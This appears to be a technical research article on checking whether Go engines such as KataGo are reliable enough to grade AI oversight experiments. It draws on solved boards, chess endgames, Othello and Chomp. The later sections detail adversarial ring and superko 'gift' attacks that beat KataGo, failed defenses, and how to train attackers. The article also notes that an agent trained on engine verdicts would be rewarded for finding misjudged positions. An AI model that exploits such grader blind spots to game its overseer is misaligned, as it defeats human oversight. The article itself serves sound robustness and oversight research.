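On 8×8, there are many more good lines, and KataGo's evaluations reversed several times. It had rated some early moves as losing that turned out to be optimal, and it had rated one line as an even draw after millions of visits before later finding that it lost. These reversals were rare but not negligible, occurring among hundreds of important variations in the first five to ten moves. According to KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries*, a live search in one opening can still give the wrong evaluation after hundreds of thousands or even millions of playouts.

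On 9×9, the first attempt at an opening book failed in early 2023 because KataGo's main network misjudged too many important lines. The developers then trained a special 9×9 network. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this network's training included large trees of positions that the main networks had significantly misjudged. With the new network, the program used up to 500,000 visits at a time and gave each position in the book at least 10,000.

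Even so, some moves in the 9×9 books, as early as White's first reply, have estimates that are not close to a win, a draw or a loss. When the developers made the books about 70% larger in February 2026, the verdicts on various lines several moves into the game changed, some from a draw to a win or loss and others from a win or loss to a draw. The earlier books had also come from very deep searches, so a single verdict from a short search on 9×9 should be trusted considerably less than theirs.

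lightvector's komi study shows the same growth in uncertainty. If the value of the empty board is 9 and KataGo judges it perfectly, Black's winning chance should be 100% at a komi of 8.5 and 0% at 9.5. The study used a 2020 network and hundreds of thousands of playouts on the smaller boards.

| Board | Komi in the book, area scoring | Black's winning chance with komi half a point lower | Black's winning chance with komi half a point higher |
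|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 9 | 99% | 2% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 85% | 1% |
| 9×9 | 7 | 70% | 13% |

On 8×8, KataGo's evaluations put the fair komi at no higher than 10 with near certainty, but at no lower than 10 with less confidence. KataGo rated some risky tactics for White as probably unsound, but if they work, the fair komi could be several points lower.

An experimenter can set aside positions with low-confidence verdicts, which would remove many more positions on 9×9 than on 7×7. A high-confidence verdict can still be wrong, as problem C.3 showed.

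### The komi on 6×5 and 6×6

The 6×5 book uses a komi of 4, which matches the value Kharma and Schintke proved for 5×6, the same board turned on its side. But the book's komi was probably not an independent prediction by KataGo. In the 2020 thread, KataGo's author, lightvector, linked to the 2009 proofs for boards up to 5×6, and so knew the result three years before the book appeared. The site describes the komi for each size only as "believed to be optimal" and doesn't explain how the books' makers chose it.

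The 2009 proof used basic ko, while the book uses positional superko, and the superko proof only came in October 2026. The komi was therefore still a prediction about superko when the book came out. But copying the older value would have given the same prediction, so its success is only weak evidence about KataGo.

The rest of the 6×5 book would make a better test. A tester could draw positions from it, preferably late ones with quick proofs, solve them with Sanko at komi 3.5 and 4.5, and count how often the book has the wrong result, allowing for the different rules on suicide. The result would apply to Friday9i's adapted network and the book's long analysis, so the tester should also run an ordinary KataGo search on the same positions to see how much worse it does.

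The 6×6 book also uses a komi of 4 under area scoring, but for this board size nobody has proved that value correct. lightvector's study had already listed 4 as the probable value for 6×6, citing "separate earlier studies", so the number is older than the May 2023 book. A solver could still confirm or refute it.

Confirming the prediction would take the usual two proofs, but proof of either a White win at komi 3.5 or a Black win at komi 4.5 would refute it. The prediction is less precise than it looks, because the board has 36 points. If every point ends up belonging to Black or White, the margin must be even, so the nearest alternatives are 2 and 6. An odd margin is possible only if some points stay neutral, as in some sekis.

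Kharma and Schintke think solving 6×6 will take a qualitative advance in method, so the test may not be possible soon. Even confirming the komi would check only one of the book's evaluations, that of the empty board where its analysis starts.

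## Deciding how far a good result carries to larger boards

An experimenter who has tested an engine on solved sizes usually wants to use it on a larger board. The argument for doing so is that the engine makes few errors on the solved sizes, so it will also make few errors beyond them. This works only under three assumptions:

- Error rates change smoothly with size, so the trend on small boards continues on larger ones.
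- Good play takes the same skills at every size.
- The engine is as well trained for the larger board as for the smaller ones.

A tester can't check these assumptions on the unsolved board. But for some games, researchers have exact answers at the larger size too, so we can see how accurate a prediction from the smaller sizes would have been.

### Chess endgames from three pieces to five

In chess endgames, the number of pieces is the equivalent of board size. Haque (2021) counted how often Leela Chess Zero threw away a win or a draw in positions with three, four and five pieces, excluding those where every move leads to the same result.

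| Visits | Error rate, three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces | Growth from four to five (unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 0.0092% | 0.23% | 1.86% | 8 times |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% | 25 times |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% | 43 times |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% | 64 times |

With 400 visits, Leela correctly played all 54,031 positions in the chosen three-piece endgames, the best possible result on a solved size. With one more piece on the board, it made 714 errors.

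If an engine makes no errors on small boards, a tester has no trend to extend to larger ones. One way around this is to switch off the search, so that the engine makes enough errors to count. Without search, the error rate grew 25-fold from three pieces to four. Another 25-fold increase would have meant 5.8% at five pieces, three times the actual rate, though overestimating errors is the safer mistake. But growth measured without search is a poor guide to the engine with search. The error rate without search grew 8-fold from four pieces to five, and applying that growth to the 1,600-visit version would have predicted an error rate eight times too low.

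A search of 1,600 visits cut the network's error rate by a factor of 535 in the four-piece endgame but only 67 in the five-piece endgame. Longer winning lines probably explain much of the difference. In a talk on these results, Haque and colleagues report that even a small search removed all errors in positions where the decisive line was shorter than 35 single moves. A forced win in the five-piece endgame can take 131 single moves.

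The five-piece figures come from a 1% sample of one endgame, queen and rook against queen, which Haque chose partly because it contains hard positions. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested six other five-piece endgames, in each of which White has two pieces against a single pawn. They ran both engines without search, and pooling their counts gives these error rates:

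| Positions | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Three pieces (queen or rook against a lone king) | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| Four pieces, seven endgames | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| Five pieces, six endgames | 1.63% | 1.69% |
| Five pieces, leaving out bishop and knight against pawn | 0.78% | 1.28% |

Stockfish's error rate rises slightly from four pieces to five, but leaving out a single endgame turns that rise into a fall of almost half. An extra piece can also make an endgame easier. When White had a rook against a pawn, Stockfish erred in 3.7% of positions, compared with 1.0% when White also had a bishop and 1.5% when White also had a knight. Leela's rate fell from 1.7% to 1.3% with the bishop but rose to 1.9% with the knight. The trend therefore depends on which positions the tester picks at each size, and one engine's error rate can rise while another's falls.

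Stockfish and Leela had their highest error rates in the same two groups of drawn endgames. With a queen against a rook, Stockfish erred in 9.6% of positions and Leela in 4.6%. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, the rates were 7.5% and 3.6%. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced errors in the four groups where Sadmine and colleagues tried it. In Haque's tests at 1,600 visits, 78 of the 89 remaining four-piece errors came from two endgames, pawn against pawn and pawn against rook.

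Uneven training may explain some of the hard cases. Haque and colleagues found that the network erred more often on positions with rare solution lengths. Such positions presumably come up less often in training, though the researchers did not check this against the training games.

Growth rates from chess shouldn't be applied to Go, because a larger Go board is a different game from start to finish. Chess gets simpler as pieces leave the board, and Leela reaches all these endgames through the same full-size game it trained on.

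### Awari programs before and after the solution

Awari is an African board game with 48 stones in twelve pits, in which each player tries to capture more than half of the stones. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the value of all 889 billion positions and found that the game is a draw. They used these values to re-evaluate the eight games that two world-champion-level programs, Marvin and Softwari, played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

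Marvin chose an optimal move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, though people had expected both programs to play almost perfectly. On average, each move lost about a quarter of a stone, and Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to the database by about 27 to 21. Some errors came as early as the third move, inside the programs' prepared opening books. Marvin won the last game despite making 13 errors in it.

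Both programs carried complete tables for positions with 34 stones or fewer. A test on those positions would have found no errors, but it would not have shown how the programs played with 35 stones or more, where they relied on search and estimates. For the same reason, a tester who wants to measure a trend for MoHex should switch off its solver and measure the tree search alone.

Experts had not noticed the problem either. The published commentary on the decisive game recommended a move that loses a stone. It also described Softwari as at least two stones behind for the rest of the game, although Softwari drew level three times. Three replies to the most popular first move lead to a draw, but players had believed that all but one of the replies lost.

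### Othello and Edax's estimates

The evidence from Othello is more favorable. In *Othello Is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that the 8×8 game is a draw, starting with estimates from Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs. Edax analyzed each of the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares for ten seconds, and for longer when the result looked close. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted values, if correct, would together prove the draw. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

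Takizawa chose the 2,587 positions with the help of Edax's own estimates, to keep the proof small, and broke ties in favor of positions common in human games. The rule of three would put Edax's error rate below about 0.12% only if the positions were a random sample. Because they weren't, they provide little evidence about Edax's accuracy on the other 99.9% of positions.

The proof also needed the values of about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Takizawa predicted these values using Edax's quick evaluation, with at most a two-move search. When a proved value contradicted the prediction, the program selected more positions to solve and tried again. Much of the computing time went into positions that Edax had rated as clearly won or lost, some of which took very long to settle. Takizawa suspects that the quick evaluation makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur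 in real games, and concludes that no cutoff on the estimated score can replace a proof.

An experimenter studying oversight might plan to keep only positions that the engine rates as lopsided. This filter probably removes many errors on ordinary positions, but it is less reliable on the strange positions that follow deliberate mistakes.

Researchers could now test the extrapolation argument fully on Othello. Takizawa has since released exact scores for 97 million positions on the 6×6 board, covering games in which one side plays perfectly and the other makes any legal move. A tester could fit a trend on boards up to 6×6, then check it against the proved values for 8×8.

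### Square and rectangular Chomp

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-type programs on four board sizes and checked their moves with an exact solver.

They also trained a variant with an added term in the training objective. Whenever the solver could find the winning moves in a training position, this term pushed the network's move probabilities toward those moves. The match rates below include only moves from winning positions.

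| Board | Program | Games without an error | Match rate in games | Match rate on positions from random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | Ordinary | 1 of 1 | 100% (9 moves) | Not reported |
| 10×10 | Ordinary | 1 of 1 | 100% (10 moves) | Not reported |
| 9×10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% (17 of 34) |
| 9×10 | Solver-assisted | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% (34 of 34) |
| 10×11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% (14 of 35) |
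| 10×11 | Solver-assisted | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% (29 of 35) |

The ordinary program got the first move wrong in all 60 games on the 9×10 board, and it did the same on 10×11. Yet it made no errors on the two square boards on either side of 9×10 in size. A tester who had seen only the square boards would have expected perfect play on 9×10, without having to extrapolate to a larger board.

Square boards are easy because the first player can win by copying. The winning first move takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner. On a 4×4 board, this leaves the following position, with P for the poisoned square:

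```
P  .  .  .
.
.
.
```

On a square board, the first player can win Chomp by leaving only a row and a column of equal length, which meet at the poisoned square P, and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves until the opponent has only P left to take. The program did this in the 9×9 game, removing 64 of the 81 squares on its first move. On 9×10, the two winning first moves remove only six and nine of the 90 squares and leave no symmetry to copy. The program had learned enough to win on square boards without learning to play Chomp in general.

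Each square-board result comes from a single game, so it is much weaker evidence than the other results. The programs also trained on only about 7,000 games per board, and with longer training the program might have mastered 9×10. Larger boards can require far more training. In Jones's Hex experiments, the computation needed rose sevenfold with each step in size. But the greater training needs of larger boards can't explain why the program did worse on 9×10 than on the larger 10×10.

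In full games on 10×11, the solver-assisted program played all 793 of its moves from winning positions correctly, but it missed the winning move in six of 35 positions reached by random play. The Wilson interval for its match rate on those positions is 67% to 92%. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on near-perfect games left it weak in positions that perfect play never reaches. On 9×10, however, it made errors in 26 of 60 games but none in the 34 sampled positions, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

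In Connect Four, the same assistance raised the match rate from 78.5% to 84.9% in games and from 58.9% to 76.8% on random positions. It also delayed the first error from about the second move to the sixth, but the program still made at least one error in every game.

### When a small board doesn't require the general rule

Nim is a simpler case of the same problem. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses if, when the heap sizes are written in binary one under another, every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Changing any one of these heaps by a single counter reverses the result.

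The rule for winning at Nim is the same for three heaps or fifty. But *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) found that AlphaZero-type programs played well on very small boards and got much worse as the number of heaps grew. They could not handle ten or more heaps. On larger boards, their value estimates were no better than guesses, because the programs had managed the small boards by searching ahead and memorizing common positions. A good result on a small board therefore can't show whether a program has learned the general rule.

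Nim is an extreme example because hiding one heap leaves no hint on the rest of the board about who is winning, while a partly covered Go or chess board still gives some. Zhou and Riis make this comparison, which suggests that Go engines will usually degrade more gradually. Go endgames made up of many separate fights come closest to Nim, since both are sums of independent games. KataGo struggled with some of the endgames that Husna and Müller built this way.

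### Fitting a trend and testing it blind

These cases don't make extrapolation useless, but the tester should try it first where it can fail visibly:

1. Use the same visits, settings and method of drawing positions at every solved size, and record a random mover's match rate at each one. Otherwise the trend may only reflect a change in how forgiving the positions are.
2. Set aside the largest solved size without looking at the engine's results on it.
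3. Plot the error rate against size for the others, fit a curve, and write down a prediction for the missing size with an interval.
4. Run the test on that size. If the result falls outside the interval, don't extrapolate.
5. If it falls inside, fit the curve again with all the solved sizes and extend it to the board the experiment will use.

Suppose a tester gives a Hex engine, with its solver off, 2,000 independent solved positions on each of four boards. It gives the wrong verdict on 4 positions on 6×6, 8 on 7×7 and 16 on 8×8. The tester keeps 9×9 for the blind test. A common choice of curve for small error rates is

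$$\ln p(n) = a + bn$$

where $p(n)$ is the error rate on an n×n board. Here the rate doubles with each step, so the curve predicts 1.6% on 9×9. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.7% to 3.9%. Allowing for chance in the new sample too, anything from about 12 to 82 errors would count as a success. The blind test can therefore catch a collapse like the one in Chomp, but not a moderate change in the trend.

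Suppose the engine makes exactly 32 errors on 9×9, as predicted.

| Sizes used in the fit | Predicted error rate on 11×11 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 to 8×8 | 6.4% | 1.0% to 41% |
| 6×6 to 9×9 | 6.4% | 2.9% to 14% |

Even with a perfect result on the blind test, the upper limit is more than twice the estimate. These intervals also depend on the curve having the right shape. If the tester fits the same four results against the number of cells instead of the side length, the prediction for 11×11 rises to about 10%. It makes sense to try several curves and plan for the worst prediction from those that pass the blind test.

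If an engine makes no errors on the solved sizes, the tester has nothing to fit. Reducing the visits will produce errors, but the chess results show that the error rate can grow much faster at high visit counts than at low ones. The tester should therefore repeat the fit at several visit counts and see how the growth changes.

KataGo has trained little, if at all, on the solved board sizes, so its errors might well become rarer from 5×6 to 9×9 and then more common again on boards where the game is harder. A trend fitted to the small boards can't separate the effect of training from the effect of difficulty. Exactly solved endgames on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 make a better series for KataGo, although they don't test earlier play.

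### Checks on the larger board itself

Several checks can find errors on an unsolved board. Some prove that an engine makes errors, but none can prove that it doesn't.

The tester can reanalyze a random sample of positions with perhaps a hundred times as many visits. In a game without draws, every changed verdict means that either the old or the new one was wrong. But some verdicts in KataGo's opening books changed only after millions of visits, so a verdict that stays the same may still change in a longer search. In one of Haque's five-piece endgames, Leela's network picked a winning move without search, but from the 37th visit to the 80,187th its search preferred moves that only draw. Repeating a 1,600-visit search with fifty times as many visits would have given another wrong answer.

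**Equivalent positions.** A Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the whole game record. If an engine names different winners for the two versions, one of the verdicts is wrong. When this happens in a share $d$ of the pairs, at least $d/2$ of all the verdicts are wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this idea to Leela and Stockfish. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who ran similar tests on language models, summarize its four checks:

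- a forced move shouldn't change the evaluation;
- rotating or reflecting a chess position without pawns or castling rights shouldn't change it;
- swapping the two sides' pieces shouldn't change it, apart from which side it favors;
- playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little.

Both engines violated all four consistency rules. Hu and colleagues also describe a later study in which Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Consistency is still a weak standard, because an engine that only counted pieces would pass the rotation and color-swap checks every time.

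In a game without draws, only one color can win from a given starting position if both sides play perfectly. If both colors win from the same position, as in AlphaZero's match against AlphaGo Zero, some of the games must contain errors. If the engine plays itself from one position and Black wins 60% of the time, at least 40% of the games contain an error.

On any board, some positions near the end of the game are simple enough to solve. The tester can play on from the experiment's positions until the solver succeeds, then step back one move at a time until the solver runs out of time, comparing the engine's evaluation with the proved value of each solved position. This works well in Hex. In Go, it requires endgames that split into separate fights, or local questions such as the life-and-death problems that Shih and colleagues solved on 19×19. These late positions are probably easier than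 those the experiment will use. If the engine's error rate rises as the solved positions get earlier, it is likely to be even higher in positions too early to solve.

A second engine with a different design may reveal errors that the first one repeats at any number of visits. The two should be about equally strong, but they may need very different amounts of search to get there. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found that Stockfish had to examine about 4.1 million positions per move to match Leela at 400. The tester should compare the engines' verdicts, not their raw scores, because their scales differ.

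### What agreement between engines can't show

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two engines' oracle error rates, $d$ the share of positions on which their verdicts differ, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. If the game has no draws, exactly one engine is wrong whenever they differ, so

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b$$

On an unsolved board, the tester can measure $d$ but not $b$. If the engines disagree often, at least one of them must have an error rate of $d/2$ or more. But they could also agree often because they make the same errors, so a low $d$ doesn't put an upper limit on either engine's error rate.

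Suppose each engine is wrong on 5% of positions:

| | Both wrong | Verdicts differ | Wrong verdicts among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Mostly shared errors | 4% | 2% | 4.1% |

Keeping only the positions on which the engines agree removes nearly all the wrong verdicts if their errors are independent, but hardly any if the errors are shared. Shared errors also make the engines look more accurate, because they disagree less. A tester who saw 2% disagreement and assumed independence would estimate each engine's error rate at about 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

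Strong engines are likely to share errors because the same positions tend to be hard for all of them. This was true of Stockfish and Leela in the chess endgames, even though they search and evaluate in quite different ways. In Go, it is difficult to find a second strong engine that differs from KataGo as much as those two differ from each other, since others, such as Leela Zero, also follow AlphaZero's design.

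On the solved sizes, the tester can measure $b$ directly and compare it with $e_1e_2$, the value expected if the engines' errors were independent. If $b$ is much larger, the engines' agreement on a bigger board adds little evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence if the two values are close, provided that the errors stay independent as the board grows.

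## Attacks that beat KataGo and what a test on small boards misses

Strong Go engines share at least one serious error. They can misjudge cyclic groups, connected stones that form a ring around other stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo by steering games into such positions. The program had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two engines that the best human players almost never beat. Comparing these engines' evaluations might not reveal the error, because all of them can make it.

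### How KataGo loses a ring

A ring needs liberties like any other group. If the opponent surrounds it from the outside and the stones inside hold out long enough, the opponent can capture the whole ring. A Go expert on the team analyzed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits:

1. The attacker opened with poor moves, and KataGo put its own winning chances above 90% before move 10.
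2. At move 20, the attacker began a small square of stones that looked doomed. KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it.
3. From move 74, the attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring.
4. At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that a player of a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and from then on the ring was lost.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

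Most of those confident estimates are probably correct verdicts, because KataGo still has a winning move. The verdict becomes wrong when KataGo misses its last chance to win. Suppose it stays wrong for 10 moves of a 250-move game. A tester who draws one random position from each such game will find the verdict correct 96% of the time, even though KataGo loses every game.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
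|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048 | 100% (1,048 wins) |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% (973 wins) |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman above about 128 visits. The attacker plays badly enough that a novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in more than 2,300 games on a public server. KataGo's wins over professionals therefore don't guarantee that it will beat a much weaker player who knows where it errs.

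People can use the attack too. After studying the game records, the team's expert won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would beat practically anyone.

### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness and trained new attackers against each defended network. The compute figures below include training for any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

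| Defense | Attack | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
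| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Attack with a larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker trained separately | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer network | Original ring attack | 393% | 2.5% | – | – |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

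In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using hand-made positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new network at 1,600 visits. After more training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

The same thing happened a year later. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attacks to KataGo's training data. Against the May network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the retrained ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May network. The new version won most of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

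**Repeated rounds.** The second defense trained the engine and the attacker in turn. In each round, the engine played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved engine. After each round, the engine won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against when it had 256 visits. But the last attacker still won 42% of its games when the engine had 65,536 visits.

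All these attackers used rings. The rings differed in size, position and interior in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, but the engine had to learn each variation almost as a new problem. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, so extending the series would have required a lot more compute.

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that they learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at about the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, but it also lost to the ring attack. They now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because an engine trained this way only meets opponents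 with its own blind spots. The attack on the transformer took several times as much compute as training the transformer.

### The gift attack

The gift attack uses the superko rule instead of a ring:

1. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two of its stones with one move.
2. The attacker captures them.
3. KataGo needs to retake the capturing stone, but this would recreate the board from before the gift, so positional superko forbids it.
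4. The attacker uses the delay to bring one of its dead groups back to life.

Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo trained with superko, its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even without the rule. Wu checked older networks and found that they misjudged these positions too.

The attack is much less effective above 1,024 visits, because KataGo can detect the danger by searching only a few moves ahead. The team's expert reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512.

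### How far more visits help

Every attack in the table that the researchers tried at several visit counts won less often as KataGo searched more. But the win rates at 65,536 visits were still 27%, 42%, 56% and 78%, far too high for an experimenter to treat that setting as safe.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of search on individual positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. At 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten. They then took five such positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with one billion visits.

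The second set was harder because the attacker had trained against opponents with more search. In samples of 25 games, the fastest capture after KataGo's last chance to prevent it took an average of 6.4 moves in games at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves in games at ten million. More visits therefore fix many of the errors already found, but an attacker can learn to create positions in which the capture is more moves away.

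These tests measured KataGo's choice of move. More search can also improve its estimate of who is winning. Tseng and colleagues built an 11×11 position that contains a ring and is winning for Black. Their transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits, but only 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

The newest network in these studies dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger network released that month because they would have had to adapt their software. KataGo has also changed its network architecture since the April 2026 network. According to its training site, the first official release to support transformers came in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer.

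No one appears to have published an attack on any of these newer networks. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a transformer won't by itself remove the weakness. KataGo's transformers may still resist rings better than theirs did, because KataGo's training data presumably includes the hand-made ring positions, which their transformer never trained on.

High ratings don't show whether a network can resist attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks. In Tseng and colleagues' training runs, the transformer and a small convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger. An experimenter should treat the 2026 networks as untested against attacks.

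### Why a low average gives no worst-case limit

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a test draws position $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the experiment produces it. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the engine's verdict on $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then the error rate in the experiment satisfies

$$\sum_x q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; R\sum_x p(x)\,e(x), \qquad R = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The test measures the sum on the right but not $R$, how much more often the experiment produces some position than the test does. With no errors in 3,000 independent positions, the upper limit on the test error rate is 0.1%. If $R$ is 1,000, the limit for the experiment is 100%, so the test rules out no error rate. If the experiment can produce positions that the test never draws, $R$ is infinite.

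Rings are very rare in ordinary games, but the attacker creates one in almost every game. If one in 10,000 of the positions the test draws from contains a misjudged ring, a sample of 3,000 will miss them all 74% of the time. Training an agent on the engine's verdicts would reward it for finding such positions.

### Whether a ring fits on a solved board

Both teams tested their attackers on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. Wang and colleagues' attacker built rings and won only on boards of at least 12×12. In the later study, the gift attack and the last attacker of the nine rounds started winning with their usual methods at 11×11, and another attacker did so only at 15×15. The attackers also won some games on 7×7 and 8×8, but by ordinary play as Black, probably because the komi favored Black.

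The later attackers played only 0.7% of their training games on 7×7, so their results are weak evidence that KataGo is safe on small boards. An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues worked on every board size when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, and the attacker then passed too and won on the official count. The attack no longer worked at 32 visits.

Nobody appears to have tried attacks on boards of up to 30 points, so the rest of this argument is inferred from the space available. Stones inside a ring cannot be captured if they have two eyes. The ring separates these stones from the edge, and the eyes must lie one point further in, because an empty point that touches the ring is not an eye. On an $a \times b$ board, both eyes must therefore fit into the central $(a-4) \times (b-4)$ points.

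On 5×6, this leaves two adjacent points, which can form only one eye. On 5×5 it leaves one point, and on every other board of up to 30 points it leaves none. The smallest board with enough room is 5×7, which has 35 points and no proved value.

The stones inside may not need two eyes, though, if they can survive long enough for the attacker to capture the ring. A ring of this kind does fit on 5×6, with X for Black and O for White:

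```
5   X  X  X  X  O  .
4   X  O  .  X  O  .
3   X  X  X  X  O  .
2   O  O  O  O  O  .
1   .  .  .  .  O  .
    A  B  C  D  E  F
```

White can capture the ring by playing C4. If Black plays C4 first and takes the stone at B4, White plays B4 and captures the ring anyway. Black can't stop this by attacking the outer white stones, because they have two eyes.

KataGo's network might misjudge this position without search. But White captures the ring on its next move, so even a short search should find the capture. Attacks that succeed at high visits need a longer sequence before the capture and enough space elsewhere for the engine to play other moves. A test on solved boards will therefore probably miss them, even if it includes every position with a ring.

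Gift positions are a better target for a test on small boards. The exchange takes up only a few points, and the 4×7 line that Kharma and Schintke corrected depends on a similar superko ban. A tester using their solver with the full game records could probably find such errors on solved boards.

### Adding a search for errors to the test

A random sample estimates how often the engine errs on ordinary positions. To learn how badly it can fail, the tester also has to look for errors deliberately, using the same board size and visit count as the experiment.

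1. **Replay known attacks.** The site *Adversarial policies in Go* has games from the published attacks. The tester can run the engine on their late positions at little cost. A good result shows only that the engine handles these particular attacks, as the KataGo networks did before each new attacker arrived.

2. **Build positions by hand.** A useful method is to make two positions that differ by one stone, which closes the ring in one and breaks it in the other, without changing who wins. When Tseng and colleagues broke the ring in their 11×11 position, the transformer's estimate for White fell from 79.9% to 1.7%, which shows that the ring caused the error. A life-and-death solver may be able to prove whether the ring can escape. Other shapes can work too. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black wins by joining separate groups whenever White threatens to cut them, yet KataGo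 lost it as Black in 40% of games against itself.

3. **Train an opponent.** The opponent plays against a fixed copy of the engine and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses the engine's network to predict the engine's replies. Training starts against the engine at one or a few visits and raises the number as the opponent improves. The original ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days, so most testers will do better to retrain one of the published attackers.

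4. **Find where the verdict reverses.** The tester looks for games in which the engine's estimate drops suddenly from a near-certain win to a loss, then works back to the last position from which the engine could still have won. If it still reports a win in the positions after its mistake, those verdicts are wrong. Wang and colleagues' expert found these turning points by hand. A solver may be able to confirm the latest ones.

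5. **Report these errors separately.** Suppose the engine is wrong on 4 of 2,000 sampled positions, and an attacker's games add 60 more wrong verdicts. Pooling them gives an error rate of 3.1%, which is far too high for ordinary positions and far too low for games against the attacker. The tester should report 0.2% for the sample and, next to it, the attacker's win rate, the engine's visits and the compute spent on the search.

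*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a less demanding alternative to the third step. MADRID searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent or relying on how the agent works inside. To use it for Go, the tester would need to limit the search to positions that can arise in the experiment and find another way to establish who is winning in each.

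The compute figure matters most when the search finds nothing. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. In the nine rounds, three attackers did poorly against the engines they trained on, but the last attacker beat those engines. If a tester stops after 100 GPU-days without a win, the engine may still have a weakness that a longer search, or one from a different starting point, would find.

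## Grading an oversight experiment with an imperfect engine

After these tests, an experimenter knows how often an engine errs on some kinds of positions and can only guess about others. Whether the engine can still grade an oversight experiment depends on which answers its errors affect. Random errors make a good overseer look slightly worse, but errors the engine shares with the agent can make the worse of two oversight methods look like the better one.

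### When errors fall at random

Suppose an overseer has to say who is winning in each position and is right in a share $a$ of them. An engine with an oracle error rate of $e$ grades the answers. In a game without draws, the engine marks an answer correct when it and the overseer are both right, and also when they are both wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

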